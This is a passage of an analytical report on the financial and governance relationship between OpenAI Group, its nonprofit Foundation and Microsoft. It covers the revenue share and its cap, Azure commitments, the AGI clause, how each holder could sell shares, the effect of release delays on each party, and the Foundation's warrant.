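The cap makes OpenAI easier to sell to new investors, as The Information's report noted, because they now know the most that OpenAI will owe Microsoft. It also benefits the Foundation. Payments to Microsoft reduce the value of every shareholder's stake, but only Microsoft receives the money, so the two can have opposite interests in a payment despite their nearly equal stakes. At the mid-2026 stakes of about 25% for Microsoft and 24% for the Foundation, a $100 payment would reduce the value of Microsoft's stake by $25, leaving it with a net gain of $75, while the Foundation would lose $24. Over the full $38 billion, before tax, Microsoft would gain $28.5 billion and the Foundation would lose about $9.1 billion.

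### OpenAI's Azure purchases

In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to offer it new computing contracts before going to another supplier. OpenAI had already made a deal with Google's cloud that summer, and it made a larger one with Amazon in February 2026 (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). In the Amazon deal, OpenAI planned to use 2 gigawatts of computing capacity on Amazon's own chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

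Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), gives revenue from OpenAI of $24.1 billion for the year to June 2026, about 7% of the company's total. This includes the revenue share and Azure sales. Revenue from OpenAI then grew quickly, reaching $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, or about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences for PCs and Surface devices.

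The annual figure of $24.1 billion combines the revenue share with Azure sales. Most of it must be for computing, because at a 20% share OpenAI would have needed about $60 billion of revenue for the share to make up even half of the total, and it earned much less than that. The revenue share costs Microsoft almost nothing to collect, but it has to build and run data centres to earn the rest. Its cloud business as a whole kept 66% of revenue after these direct costs, and the margin on a customer as large as OpenAI may well be lower.

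Microsoft's commercial backlog, the contracted revenue from business customers that it has not yet earned, is the better measure of what OpenAI has promised. The backlog was $392 billion in September 2025, before the new commitment, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. Three months later it was $625 billion. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of this, about $281 billion.

The backlog has since grown more slowly. Microsoft (2026) reported $627 billion for March 2026, and AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* gives $677 billion for September. OpenAI's 45% share dates from December 2025, but it can be roughly updated. Microsoft recorded $34.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the 15 months to September 2026, so less than that came after December. If OpenAI neither added to its orders nor cancelled any, between $247 billion and $281 billion was still outstanding in September,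 or roughly 36% to 42% of the backlog. Microsoft signed another large Azure contract that quarter, and the share would be higher if the customer was OpenAI.

OpenAI did not announce an end date for the $250 billion commitment. At the September quarter's pace of $40 billion a year, it would last more than six years, or longer if the revenue share is subtracted from that $40 billion.

These orders expose Microsoft to OpenAI's finances in a way that its shares alone would not, because Microsoft has to provide the computing capacity before it can bill for it. In June 2026 Microsoft owed $443.5 billion in future lease payments, for all its customers and its own use. It warns investors that partners may delay or reduce their purchases. If OpenAI ran short of money, Microsoft could have to find other customers for its data centres. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion in June 2026, equal to a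 quarter of the year's revenue from OpenAI. That may partly reflect the October 2025 terms, which spread the revenue-share payments over a longer period.

### First release on Azure

Microsoft has the right to have OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, which remains from an earlier exclusive arrangement. Until January 2025 Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider, and until April 2026 no other cloud could offer the API. Developers who wanted OpenAI's models through a large cloud had to become Azure customers, and many presumably bought other Azure services too.

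The remaining right is worth less, and how much less depends on the length of the head start, which OpenAI did not specify. On the day of the announcement, Amazon's chief executive said OpenAI's models would reach Amazon's customers within weeks. The right also does not apply where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, both conditions must be met, so OpenAI could not go elsewhere first just because Azure lacked a feature that Microsoft was willing to add. Foley takes the phrase to mean "unable or unwilling", which would give OpenAI more freedom. No end date has appeared for this right either.

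### The stake's effect on Microsoft's earnings

Microsoft records revenue from OpenAI as it does revenue from any other customer. It accounts for its shares separately under the equity method, so its own profit reflects its portion of OpenAI's profits and losses.

Microsoft's results from its OpenAI investment were erratic in the year to June 2026. PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code* reports a loss of $3.1 billion for the first quarter. In the second quarter, when the restructuring took place, the investment added $7.6 billion to net income, which Microsoft (2026) reported as $38.5 billion with the investment and $30.9 billion without it. The last row below is calculated from the annual total of $5.0 billion after tax.

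| Quarter ending | Effect of the OpenAI investment on Microsoft's net income |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | −$3.1 billion |
| December 2025 | +$7.6 billion |
| March 2026 | −$14 million |
| June 2026 | about +$0.5 billion (calculated) |

The September 2025 figure led to one of the few outside estimates of OpenAI's losses. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* (2025) gives a quarterly loss of $11.5 billion, which is $3.1 billion divided by Microsoft's 27% stake. The estimate is approximate because the $3.1 billion is an after-tax figure and the 27% stake dates from after the quarter ended.

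In June 2026 Microsoft carried all its equity-method investments, including OpenAI, at a total of $12.0 billion, a small fraction of what its OpenAI shares were worth at the March valuation. Its reported profit leaves out nearly all of the gain on those shares and most of the swings in OpenAI's price.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms originally covered only technology short of AGI. OpenAI stated on its website that the nonprofit's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, which it defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Together with the profit caps, this exclusion kept the most valuable technology OpenAI might build from going to its investors.

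In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial definition of AGI the year before. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive, about $100 billion in total. The test had little to do with how capable a system was, so a set of unremarkable but very profitable products might have passed. It protected Microsoft, which would keep its licence until OpenAI could pay its early investors everything it owed them. Press accounts did not make clear whether the board could also still declare AGI on its own judgement.

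While the board had that power, the clause gave the nonprofit and Microsoft opposing interests. A declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's best technology and left OpenAI free to sell it to anyone or withhold it. The board therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute any declaration, however good the evidence. The power gave the board leverage in negotiations even if it was never used, because whenever Microsoft planned a product around OpenAI's future models, it had to consider that a board it did not control could end its access to them.

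Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts had to verify the declaration before it took effect. OpenAI did not announce who would choose the experts or what definition of AGI they would use. The panel reduced the risk of a premature declaration, but it could not act until OpenAI declared AGI.

The other change was that Microsoft's licence to models and products would continue after AGI, through 2032, "with appropriate safety guardrails". A verified declaration of AGI would still have ended the revenue share, Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to research methods. If OpenAI had owed Microsoft $5 billion a year in revenue share, ending those payments would have cost Microsoft $3.65 billion a year after its gain as a shareholder, based on the October 2025 stakes. It would also have increased the value of the Foundation's shares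 by $1.3 billion a year. The experts were independent, but the organisation asking for their verdict would have had a large financial interest in it.

Under the April 2026 terms, revenue-share payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Foley concludes that the AGI condition is gone. That is clearly true of the revenue share, and exclusivity has ended whether or not AGI arrives, but it may not be true of access to research methods. Neither company announced a change to the October rule on that access, so an AGI declaration verified by the expert panel might still end Microsoft's access before 2030.

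For the most part, declaring AGI no longer shifts money between the two shareholders. OpenAI's directors could say they believe the company has built AGI without starting a dispute over billions of dollars, or deny it without seeming to protect Microsoft's contract. Microsoft no longer has a reason to want OpenAI's technology to stay just below the legal threshold for AGI. Both shareholders benefit through their shares if a more capable system earns more.

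In exchange, the Foundation gave up its power under the old clause to withhold AGI from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, even if Microsoft objected. No other part of the new structure replaces that power. Microsoft now has a right to such a system through 2032. The scope of that right depends heavily on the phrase "appropriate safety guardrails", which neither company has explained in public. It is unclear whether the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt OpenAI Group's releases, could stop Microsoft from using a model it had already received.

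A defender of the change could reply that the old power was hard to use. The board would have had to declare AGI against the wishes of its main supplier of computing, probably during a lawsuit over the definition, and the profit test may have already weakened the board's position. That is a good argument against the clause as a source of income or bargaining power, but a weaker one for licensing AGI to Microsoft, since the companies could have removed AGI from the payment terms and still left it out of the licence. The concession that matters most for the mission therefore came in October 2025, when the companies extended the licence past AGI, while the April terms mainly removed a financial distortion.

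### Microsoft as a competitor

The October 2025 agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, including by using OpenAI's intellectual property. Until OpenAI declares AGI, models that Microsoft develops with that intellectual property are subject to limits on computing power, but OpenAI described these limits as far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

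Microsoft had already begun building its own models. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes MAI-1-preview as the first foundation model, or general-purpose AI model, that the company trained entirely in-house. In November 2025, Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. By April 2026, it was using its own models to generate images in Bing and PowerPoint and preparing another to transcribe speech in Copilot and Teams. It released seven more models in June, including one for writing code. According to Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, the contract changes let Microsoft compete directly with OpenAI.

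Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's own research and models will set it apart in the long run, according to remarks quoted by CRN Asia. Its models also save money. Microsoft said that its new transcription model used processors 67% more efficiently, and that the gain for image generation was up to 260%.

Microsoft also buys from and invests in OpenAI's rivals. Its Foundry service offers customers more than 11,000 models, including some from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity. The arrangement resembles Microsoft's original deal with OpenAI. David Berry, an analyst whom Foley quotes, thinks working with Anthropic is a way for Microsoft to reduce its exposure to OpenAI.

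That exposure is still large. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an estimate, drawn from Microsoft's filings, that about 70% of its AI revenue comes from OpenAI. The estimate is plausible, because Microsoft put its AI revenue at an annual rate of $37 billion in April 2026, and the $24.1 billion it received from OpenAI over the fiscal year is 65% of that. But OpenAI mostly provides this revenue as a customer. Better in-house models would let Microsoft rely less on OpenAI's technology in Copilot, but they would not replace OpenAI's spending on Azure.

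Owning a quarter of OpenAI Group only partly discourages Microsoft from competing with it. Suppose a company cancels a $1 million contract with OpenAI and buys a Microsoft model instead. Microsoft gains $1 million of revenue. It loses $200,000 of revenue share, if OpenAI has not yet reached the cap, and another $200,000 through its shares, which is a quarter of the $800,000 that OpenAI would have kept. Microsoft is $600,000 better off, leaving aside both companies' costs and any Azure services that OpenAI would have bought to serve the customer. The Foundation, which has no competing product, loses about $190,000 through its shares.

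## How could each of them sell its shares, and what would it give up?

The Foundation could sell every ordinary share it owns and still appoint OpenAI Group's whole board, because the California Attorney General's memorandum and the charter both tie its control to its Class N shares.

Microsoft has no special share, so it would lose votes with every share it sold. It would probably keep its contracts, because the announced terms mention no minimum shareholding and a supplier and licensee does not normally need to own part of its customer. However, the full contracts are private and could contain a minimum.

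A sale would also change Microsoft's incentives under those contracts. With a 10% stake, its net gain from each $100 of revenue share would be $90 instead of $75. It would also gain more from competing with OpenAI. In the earlier example of a customer who moves a $1 million contract from OpenAI to Microsoft, Microsoft's gain would rise from $600,000 to $720,000 with a 10% stake, and to $800,000 with no stake.

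### The effect on a vote to remove directors

The Foundation's ordinary shares matter most in a two-thirds vote to remove a director. Not For Private Gain pointed out in 2025 that dilution could weaken the protection these shares give. Selling shares could weaken that protection faster than dilution.

The table extends the earlier calculation to smaller Foundation stakes, again for both versions of the rule. It starts from the June 2026 stakes and assumes that investors other than Microsoft buy whatever the Foundation sells. The last two columns give the proportion of the other holders' shares needed to remove a director.

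| Foundation's stake | Shares that count | With Microsoft | Without Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% (no sale) | All ordinary shares | 82% | impossible |
| 24% (no sale) | All except the Foundation's | 50% | 99% |
| 12% | All ordinary shares | 66% | impossible |
| 12% | All except the Foundation's | 53% | 93% |
| 0% | Same in both versions | 56% | 89% |

If all ordinary shares count in a vote to remove a director, selling shares would weaken the Foundation. Once its stake fell to about 8%, the other holders could remove a director without Microsoft's help. If the Foundation's shares don't count, selling them would make a removal backed by Microsoft slightly harder, because the buyers' votes would reduce Microsoft's share of the total. In either case the Foundation could fill the empty seats, so it would keep control of the board.

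### Selling before a public offering

Until OpenAI Group lists its shares, either holder would have to find private buyers. Private companies usually restrict such sales, for instance by requiring the company's consent or giving it the right to buy the shares first. *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* mentions ownership restrictions in the charter but gives no details. The Foundation chooses the directors who would apply any such rules, but as a controlling shareholder it could not safely demand an exemption for itself while denying one to Microsoft.

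Other shareholders have already found ways to sell. In August 2026, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. This was a tender offer, in which a buyer offers a set price to many shareholders at once. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital is selling part of its stake, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Thrive Capital's first investor letter shows how completely OpenAI has come to define it*. Lightspeed, another venture capital firm, is raising $600 million for a continuation fund, a new fund that buys assets from an older one under the same manager. The fund will hold shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies, according to Dina (2026) in *Lightspeed's continuation fund*.

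These sales are small compared with the two largest stakes. The whole August tender offer came to about 3.5% of the value of the Foundation's shares at the same price. A much larger buyback from the Foundation would also increase Microsoft's stake. If OpenAI Group bought half of the Foundation's shares and cancelled them, the Foundation would be left with about 14%, and Microsoft would go from 25% to 28% without spending anything.

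OpenAI's latest funding round gives some idea of how much outside investors will buy. In September 2026 OpenAI planned to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it had received $11 billion by 6 November. It had not completed the round by 1 December. At $1.25 trillion, the Foundation's stake would be worth roughly $275 billion to $300 billion, and Microsoft's slightly more. To sell a quarter of its stake at that valuation, either shareholder would need more than three times as much money from investors as OpenAI was seeking.

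The $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 may overstate the demand for a large block of existing shares. Nvidia and Amazon took part in that round, and both sell OpenAI products it uses to build and run its models. When they buy new shares, OpenAI can spend the money on those products. Suppliers would have less reason to buy existing shares from the Foundation or Microsoft, because the seller would receive the money instead.

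A large sale would also compete with OpenAI's fundraising. Deutscher cites a July report by The Information that OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres. The directors on both boards are responsible for finding that money, and they would have to decide whether the charity should approach the same investors at the same time.

A sale could also lower the share price. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% of OpenAI Group is worth $25 billion, the amount the Foundation has committed to grants. If selling that 2% pushed the share price down by 5%, the Foundation would receive $23.75 billion, and its remaining 22% would be worth $13.75 billion less. Microsoft would lose about $15.6 billion on paper without selling anything. The 5% is only an illustration, and the price might recover.

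### What buyers would read into a sale

Buyers could read a sudden sale by the Foundation as a warning about OpenAI Group's plans or finances, because the Foundation's directors see both. The Foundation could reasonably explain that it needs cash for grants and has almost all its wealth in one company. That explanation would be easier to believe if the Foundation sold a fixed amount every quarter, on a schedule published in advance.

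Microsoft would have more trouble explaining a large sale. It is highly profitable and doesn't obviously need the money. It also supplies OpenAI with computing, so investors might conclude that it doubted OpenAI's ability to pay for what it had ordered. A careless sale could therefore damage Microsoft's own business by making it harder for OpenAI to raise the money for its many outstanding Azure orders.

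Tax gives Microsoft another reason to wait. Its shares are now worth so much more than it paid for them that nearly all the proceeds of a sale would probably count as taxable profit. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, it would owe about $2 billion on a $10 billion sale. The Foundation, as a charity, would normally owe no federal income tax on the same sale.

Microsoft's announced agreements with OpenAI do not require it to keep its shares, and it has not published a plan to sell them. Deutscher reports that Microsoft invested in at least four of OpenAI's earlier funding rounds, including the one in March 2026, and names it as a possible participant in the latest.

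If Microsoft sold shares, or if dilution continued, its stake could fall below 20%. American accounting rules presume that an investor with 20% or more has significant influence, which is the basis for the equity method that Microsoft uses. Below that level, once OpenAI was listed, Microsoft might have to report changes in the market value of its OpenAI shares as profit or loss. With a 19% stake in a company worth $1.25 trillion, a 10% fall in the share price would then reduce its pre-tax profit by about $24 billion. Microsoft could argue that its contracts still gave it significant influence, and so keep using the equity method.

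### The planned public offering

A listing would give both holders a market with many more buyers, but the date has slipped. After OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing for a different reason, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes.

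Both reasons may have played a part. The trillion-dollar target no longer explains the delay, because private investors have since bought shares at a higher valuation. But OpenAI's trouble filling its latest funding round suggests that safety may not be the only reason to wait. Rising costs are a reason to go public sooner, since a company with OpenAI's commitments will find it hard to rely on private money for long.

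Even after a listing, neither holder could sell freely right away. The banks that run an offering usually ask existing shareholders to agree to a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period, commonly 180 days. If OpenAI listed in June 2027 on those terms, the Foundation and Microsoft would have to wait until about December to sell, unless the banks let them sell some shares in the offering itself. OpenAI has not published its terms. It must release its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, and the prospectus should describe the lock-ups, the classes of shares and the largest holders.

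The Foundation would face a further limit because it controls the company. Rule 144 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, caps a controlling shareholder's ordinary market sales in any three months at 1% of the shares of that class or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is larger. At 1% of the company every three months, the Foundation would need six years to sell a 24% stake. It could sell faster through an offering with its own prospectus. The same limit would apply to Microsoft only if its stake and contracts amounted to control.

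Inside information could be a bigger obstacle for the Foundation. A shareholder may not trade on important facts that the public doesn't know, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee produces such facts. If the committee were considering whether to halt a major release, the Foundation could not sell shares and then announce the halt. It could avoid some of this difficulty by setting up an automatic selling plan while it held no such information. Microsoft might need one too, because its licence gives it early knowledge of OpenAI's technology.

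### Whether the Class N powers would survive a listing

Nothing in the California memorandum ends the Class N powers when OpenAI lists. Stock exchanges also accept companies in which one holder's shares carry extra votes, so a listing would not force the Foundation to give up its powers. Companies commonly adopt a new charter when they go public, and the Foundation could lose the powers in that charter, but only if it consented.

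The Foundation may also be able to veto the offering itself. Its right to approve new voting shares does not cover Class B shares issued in an acquisition or "similar transaction", but selling shares to the public for cash does not look like an acquisition. OpenAI Group could authorise more Class B shares without the Foundation's approval, but on the most natural reading it would need that approval to sell them to the public. Offering shares that carry no vote on directors would avoid this requirement.

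The Foundation's board could therefore insist on keeping its powers as a condition of the listing. It is harder to predict whether it would, since most of its members would also be responsible for the offering's success. Not For Private Gain (2026) asks OpenAI to confirm that the Safety and Security Committee's contractual rights will also survive, and asks the Foundation to publish any written approvals the offering requires. Outsiders could then see what the Foundation had conceded, which they could not learn from the private notice to the attorney general.

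### Why tax law does not force the Foundation to sell

The Foundation can keep its stake because it is a public charity. A private foundation must generally spend about 5% of its investment assets each year on its charitable work. Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation at roughly $200 billion, so under that rule it would have to spend about $10 billion a year. The Foundation announced in March 2026 that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. A private foundation with so little of its wealth in cash would have to sell shares or give them away every year.

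The rules on business holdings would be even harder to meet. A private foundation and its insiders together can generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, which is normally measured by its power to elect directors. The Foundation's ordinary stake would be slightly over that limit, and its Class N shares would put it far over, so it would have to give up control of OpenAI Group as well as some of its shares.

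OpenAI's nonprofit was a public charity well before the restructuring. It filed its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 on Form 990, which private foundations cannot use.

The Foundation could lose that status by investing the money from a sale. Charities most commonly qualify by showing that at least a third of their support over five years comes from the public, or at least a tenth if other facts show that they are publicly supported. Dividends and interest count toward total support, but profits from selling shares do not. Suppose the Foundation relied on this test, sold $50 billion of shares and put the proceeds in bonds paying 4%. It would earn $2 billion of interest a year and would need about $220 million a year of qualifying public support to reach even the one-tenth threshold. It could avoid the problem by spending the proceeds quickly, which would also answer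 Not For Private Gain's complaint that its grantmaking is too slow.

### Notice to the attorneys general, and sales so far

The Foundation doesn't appear to need permission from California or Delaware to sell ordinary shares. Such sales are not on California's list of changes that require 21 days' notice. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Delaware is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". Even a sale of the Foundation's entire ordinary stake would not clearly fall under either rule if it did not affect the Class N shares.

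The attorneys general could still intervene after a sale. The shares are charitable assets, which the Foundation's directors must sell for a fair price and for the benefit of the mission. The attorneys general would have clear grounds to challenge a cheap sale to a director's business partner, but a much weaker case against a sale at a fair price that turned out to be badly timed.

There is no public report of the Foundation selling shares by early December 2026. Ownership figures that circulated in 2026 show its stake and Microsoft's shrinking at almost the same rate, as they would if neither had sold much. But the figures are too rounded to reveal a sale of a few billion dollars, which is the most the Foundation would need for its first year of larger grants. It could also have borrowed against its shares or received a donation.

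The Foundation could probably sell ordinary shares without losing its warrant. OpenAI describes the warrant as an addition to the 26% stake, but has not published the terms. The Foundation would give up future gains on the shares it sold, in exchange for money it could spend now and less dependence on one company.

### The proposed 5% stake for the US government

The Foundation could also lose shares without being paid for them. A July 2026 article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had offered the US government 5% of its shares to win the Trump administration's support. Not For Private Gain describes a wider proposal in which several AI companies would each give up 5%. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not said whether it would issue new shares or transfer existing ones, possibly the Foundation's.

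The table shows the difference, again starting from the June 2026 stakes.

| Where the 5% comes from | Foundation | Microsoft | Everyone else | US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 24% | 25% | 51% | 0% |
| New shares | 22.8% | 23.75% | 48.45% | 5% |
| The Foundation's shares | 19% | 25% | 51% | 5% |

At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the government's stake would be worth $62.5 billion. If OpenAI Group issued new shares for it, the Foundation would give up $15 billion of that value and Microsoft about $15.6 billion. If the Foundation supplied the shares, it alone would give up the full $62.5 billion.

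The second arrangement would be hard to defend. A charity can give assets to a government for a public purpose, and the Foundation's directors might argue that a public stake in OpenAI would spread the benefits of AGI more widely. But if the gift was meant to win political support for OpenAI Group, most of the gain would go to the company's other shareholders, who own about three-quarters of it. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI would have an advantage over competitors that issued new shares, because its other investors would avoid dilution. It has asked OpenAI to confirm that the shares will not come from the Foundation.

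The Foundation would probably have a say in either case. Its board would have to agree to give away the Foundation's shares, and OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's written approval to issue new shares that carried a vote on directors. OpenAI Group would not need the Foundation's consent to issue the government new shares without that vote, but the Foundation would still have chosen the directors who issued them.

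## Who loses what if OpenAI delays a release?

When OpenAI Group delays a model, it loses the sales the model would have brought in during the delay, and some customers may sign with a competitor and stay there. The Foundation and Microsoft both bear part of this loss through their ordinary shares. The Foundation is also exposed through its warrant, and Microsoft through its contracts. But Microsoft also sells its own models and those of OpenAI's competitors, so it can win some of the customers OpenAI loses.

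The size of the loss depends mostly on whether customers wait. If a new model would add $10 billion a year to OpenAI's revenue and the company postpones it by three months, OpenAI loses $2.5 billion in sales if every customer waits, or 0.2% of its $1.25 trillion valuation. If the delay instead pushes all of OpenAI's growth back by three months, and its value would otherwise have risen by 20% a year, the company is worth about 4.5% less at any later date than it would have been, or $56 billion at the same valuation.

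There is little public evidence about which case is more realistic. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a slowdown in the first half of 2026 and faster growth after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. That suggests new models matter a great deal to growth, although Brockman also credited OpenAI's coding tools and its ChatGPT Work application. Customers can switch to competitors. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier, while OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by 77%.

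### The loss on ordinary shares

If OpenAI Group's share price falls, the Foundation and Microsoft lose the same percentage of the value of their stakes and nearly the same number of dollars, but they differ in what else they own.

Microsoft's market value was $3.96 trillion on 10 November 2026, according to Baystreet.ca's *Microsoft Surpasses Nvidia’s Market Capitalization*. At OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, a 25% stake is worth about $312 billion, or about 8% of Microsoft's market value. Using the lower ownership figures that circulated in 2026, the stake is worth about 7% of Microsoft's market value.

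Almost all of the Foundation's assets are OpenAI shares and rights to more of them, and the value of both rises and falls with OpenAI's share price.

The table uses the mid-2026 stakes of 24% and 25% and leaves out the warrant.

| Fall in OpenAI Group's value | Foundation's loss | Share of its assets | Microsoft's loss | Share of its market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6 billion | about 2% | $6.25 billion | 0.16% |
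| 10% | $30 billion | about 10% | $31 billion | 0.8% |
| 50% | $150 billion | about 50% | $156 billion | 3.9% |

By this measure, the Foundation depends on OpenAI's share price about twelve times as heavily as Microsoft does. The comparison slightly understates Microsoft's dependence, because Microsoft's market value includes the profit that investors expect from its contracts with OpenAI. Microsoft would therefore lose more than its stake if OpenAI collapsed.

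It is less clear what the Foundation would have to give up if it lost $6 billion on paper. It approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to early December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to the Chinese news service 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Even if OpenAI lost 90% of its value, the Foundation's shares would still be worth $30 billion, more than the $25 billion it has committed to grants.

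A delay could still hurt the Foundation if it made the shares harder to sell, since grants require cash. A long delay might postpone OpenAI's stock market listing, which would be the easiest way to raise that cash. For the next few years, the Foundation's spending depends much more on how many shares it can sell than on whether its stake is worth $300 billion or $294 billion.

### Microsoft's revenue share

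OpenAI's payments to Microsoft end in 2030, so Microsoft may not recover later what it misses during a delay. It would lose that money for good only if the payments end before OpenAI reaches the cap on them, which would take $190 billion of revenue if the reported figures are right.

If counting began in May 2026 and OpenAI's revenue stayed at $50 billion a year, cumulative revenue would reach about $233 billion by the end of 2030. A delay would reduce Microsoft's total only if it removed more than $43 billion of that revenue.

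Smaller losses would only postpone the payments to Microsoft. Suppose a delay cost OpenAI $10 billion of revenue in 2027. Microsoft would then receive $2 billion in 2030 instead of 2027. If Microsoft could earn 8% a year on its money, the three-year wait would cost it about $0.4 billion.

If OpenAI's revenue averaged only $35 billion a year, the company would never reach the cap, and Microsoft would lose the full $2 billion. Revenue would have to fall markedly for that to happen. OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow between September and November 2026, and EconoTimes reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections, but $50 billion a year is still well above the $41 billion average needed to reach the cap.

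The end date could also give the two shareholders opposing interests. Suppose OpenAI is still below the cap in late 2030 and moves a release from December to January. If $1 billion of sales moves with it, OpenAI saves $200 million in payments to Microsoft. Microsoft loses that amount but regains a quarter of it through its shares, for a net loss of $150 million. The Foundation gains $48 million.

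### Microsoft's licence and Azure sales

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products expires at the end of 2032. If all of OpenAI's future models arrive six months late, Microsoft misses the last six months of progress it would have received under the licence. For example, it would have to negotiate for a model that slipped from December 2032 to June 2033. The Foundation's shares have no end date, and a licence fee from Microsoft in 2033 would make them more valuable.

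Halting a public release might hurt Microsoft less than other customers, because its licence may already give it rights to models that OpenAI uses only internally. Microsoft could at least use such a model to evaluate and improve its own products.

OpenAI's Azure purchases would probably hold up during a short delay, because OpenAI needs computing power to train and test an unreleased model and has ordered many years' worth in advance. But Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue falls as soon as OpenAI's sales do. Microsoft does not publish how much it receives from each source. 杨's *微软AI营收严重依赖OpenAI，营收占比或达70%* reports that Jackson Ader, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, considers the split an important open question and would think better of the business if more of the money came from services. Since most of the money must be for computing, a delay of a few months should reduce Microsoft's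 revenue from OpenAI only slightly.

A delay long enough to frighten investors would be more serious, because OpenAI pays for much of its computing with money it raises. If OpenAI could no longer pay, Microsoft would lose OpenAI as a customer and much of the value of its OpenAI shares at the same time.

### Customers who switch to another model

Microsoft has prepared for customers who do not want to depend on one developer. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*, reports that Satya Nadella used Microsoft's July earnings call to present its products as the best way to use any of a variety of models. A customer who tires of waiting for OpenAI can therefore switch to another developer's model and remain a Microsoft customer.

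Leaving aside both companies' costs, as in the earlier example of a switched contract, Microsoft profits from a delay if it wins enough of the sales OpenAI loses with its own models. If OpenAI will not reach the cap on the revenue share, each $1 billion of lost sales costs Microsoft $400 million, so Microsoft has to win more than 40% of them to come out ahead. If OpenAI will reach the cap anyway, the total it pays Microsoft under the revenue share stays the same. Microsoft then loses only $250 million, through its shares, and has to win more than 25% of the lost sales.

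Reselling a competitor's model is less profitable for Microsoft. If it kept a fifth of the revenue from the Anthropic models it sold, for example, it could win every customer OpenAI lost and still not make up for the fall in the value of its OpenAI shares.

Microsoft's own models are useful for transcription, images and some coding, but a customer waiting for OpenAI's most capable model would be more likely to choose one from Anthropic or Google. Microsoft would therefore lose money from most delays, though less than its 25% stake suggests. It might not lose money if OpenAI delayed a transcription or image model. The Foundation would lose $192 million to $240 million for each $1 billion of sales OpenAI lost, wherever the customers went.

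### How the Foundation's warrant works

The Foundation also has a warrant that makes it more sensitive to slow growth than its shares alone would. OpenAI says the warrant gives the Foundation additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation receives more equity the further the price is above a set level when the warrant expires. If the 15 years began at the restructuring, they end in October 2040.

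OpenAI has not published the set price or the number of shares. The natural reading is that the set price is ten times the price in October 2025. Call the set price *K*, the final price *P* and the number of shares covered *N*. The warrant's payoff is then

*N* × max(0, *P* − *K*)

where "max" means the larger of the two values, so that the payoff can never be negative. If the final price is below *K*, the Foundation simply lets the warrant expire. If it is above *K*, the Foundation can buy *N* shares at *K* that are worth *P* each.

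The Foundation need not find cash to buy the shares. Companies often settle a warrant by withholding enough shares to cover the purchase price. The Foundation would then receive *N*(*P* − *K*)/*P* shares without paying cash. It would receive a sixth of *N* at 12 times the original price, and half at 20 times. This fits OpenAI's statement that the amount of equity grows with the price.

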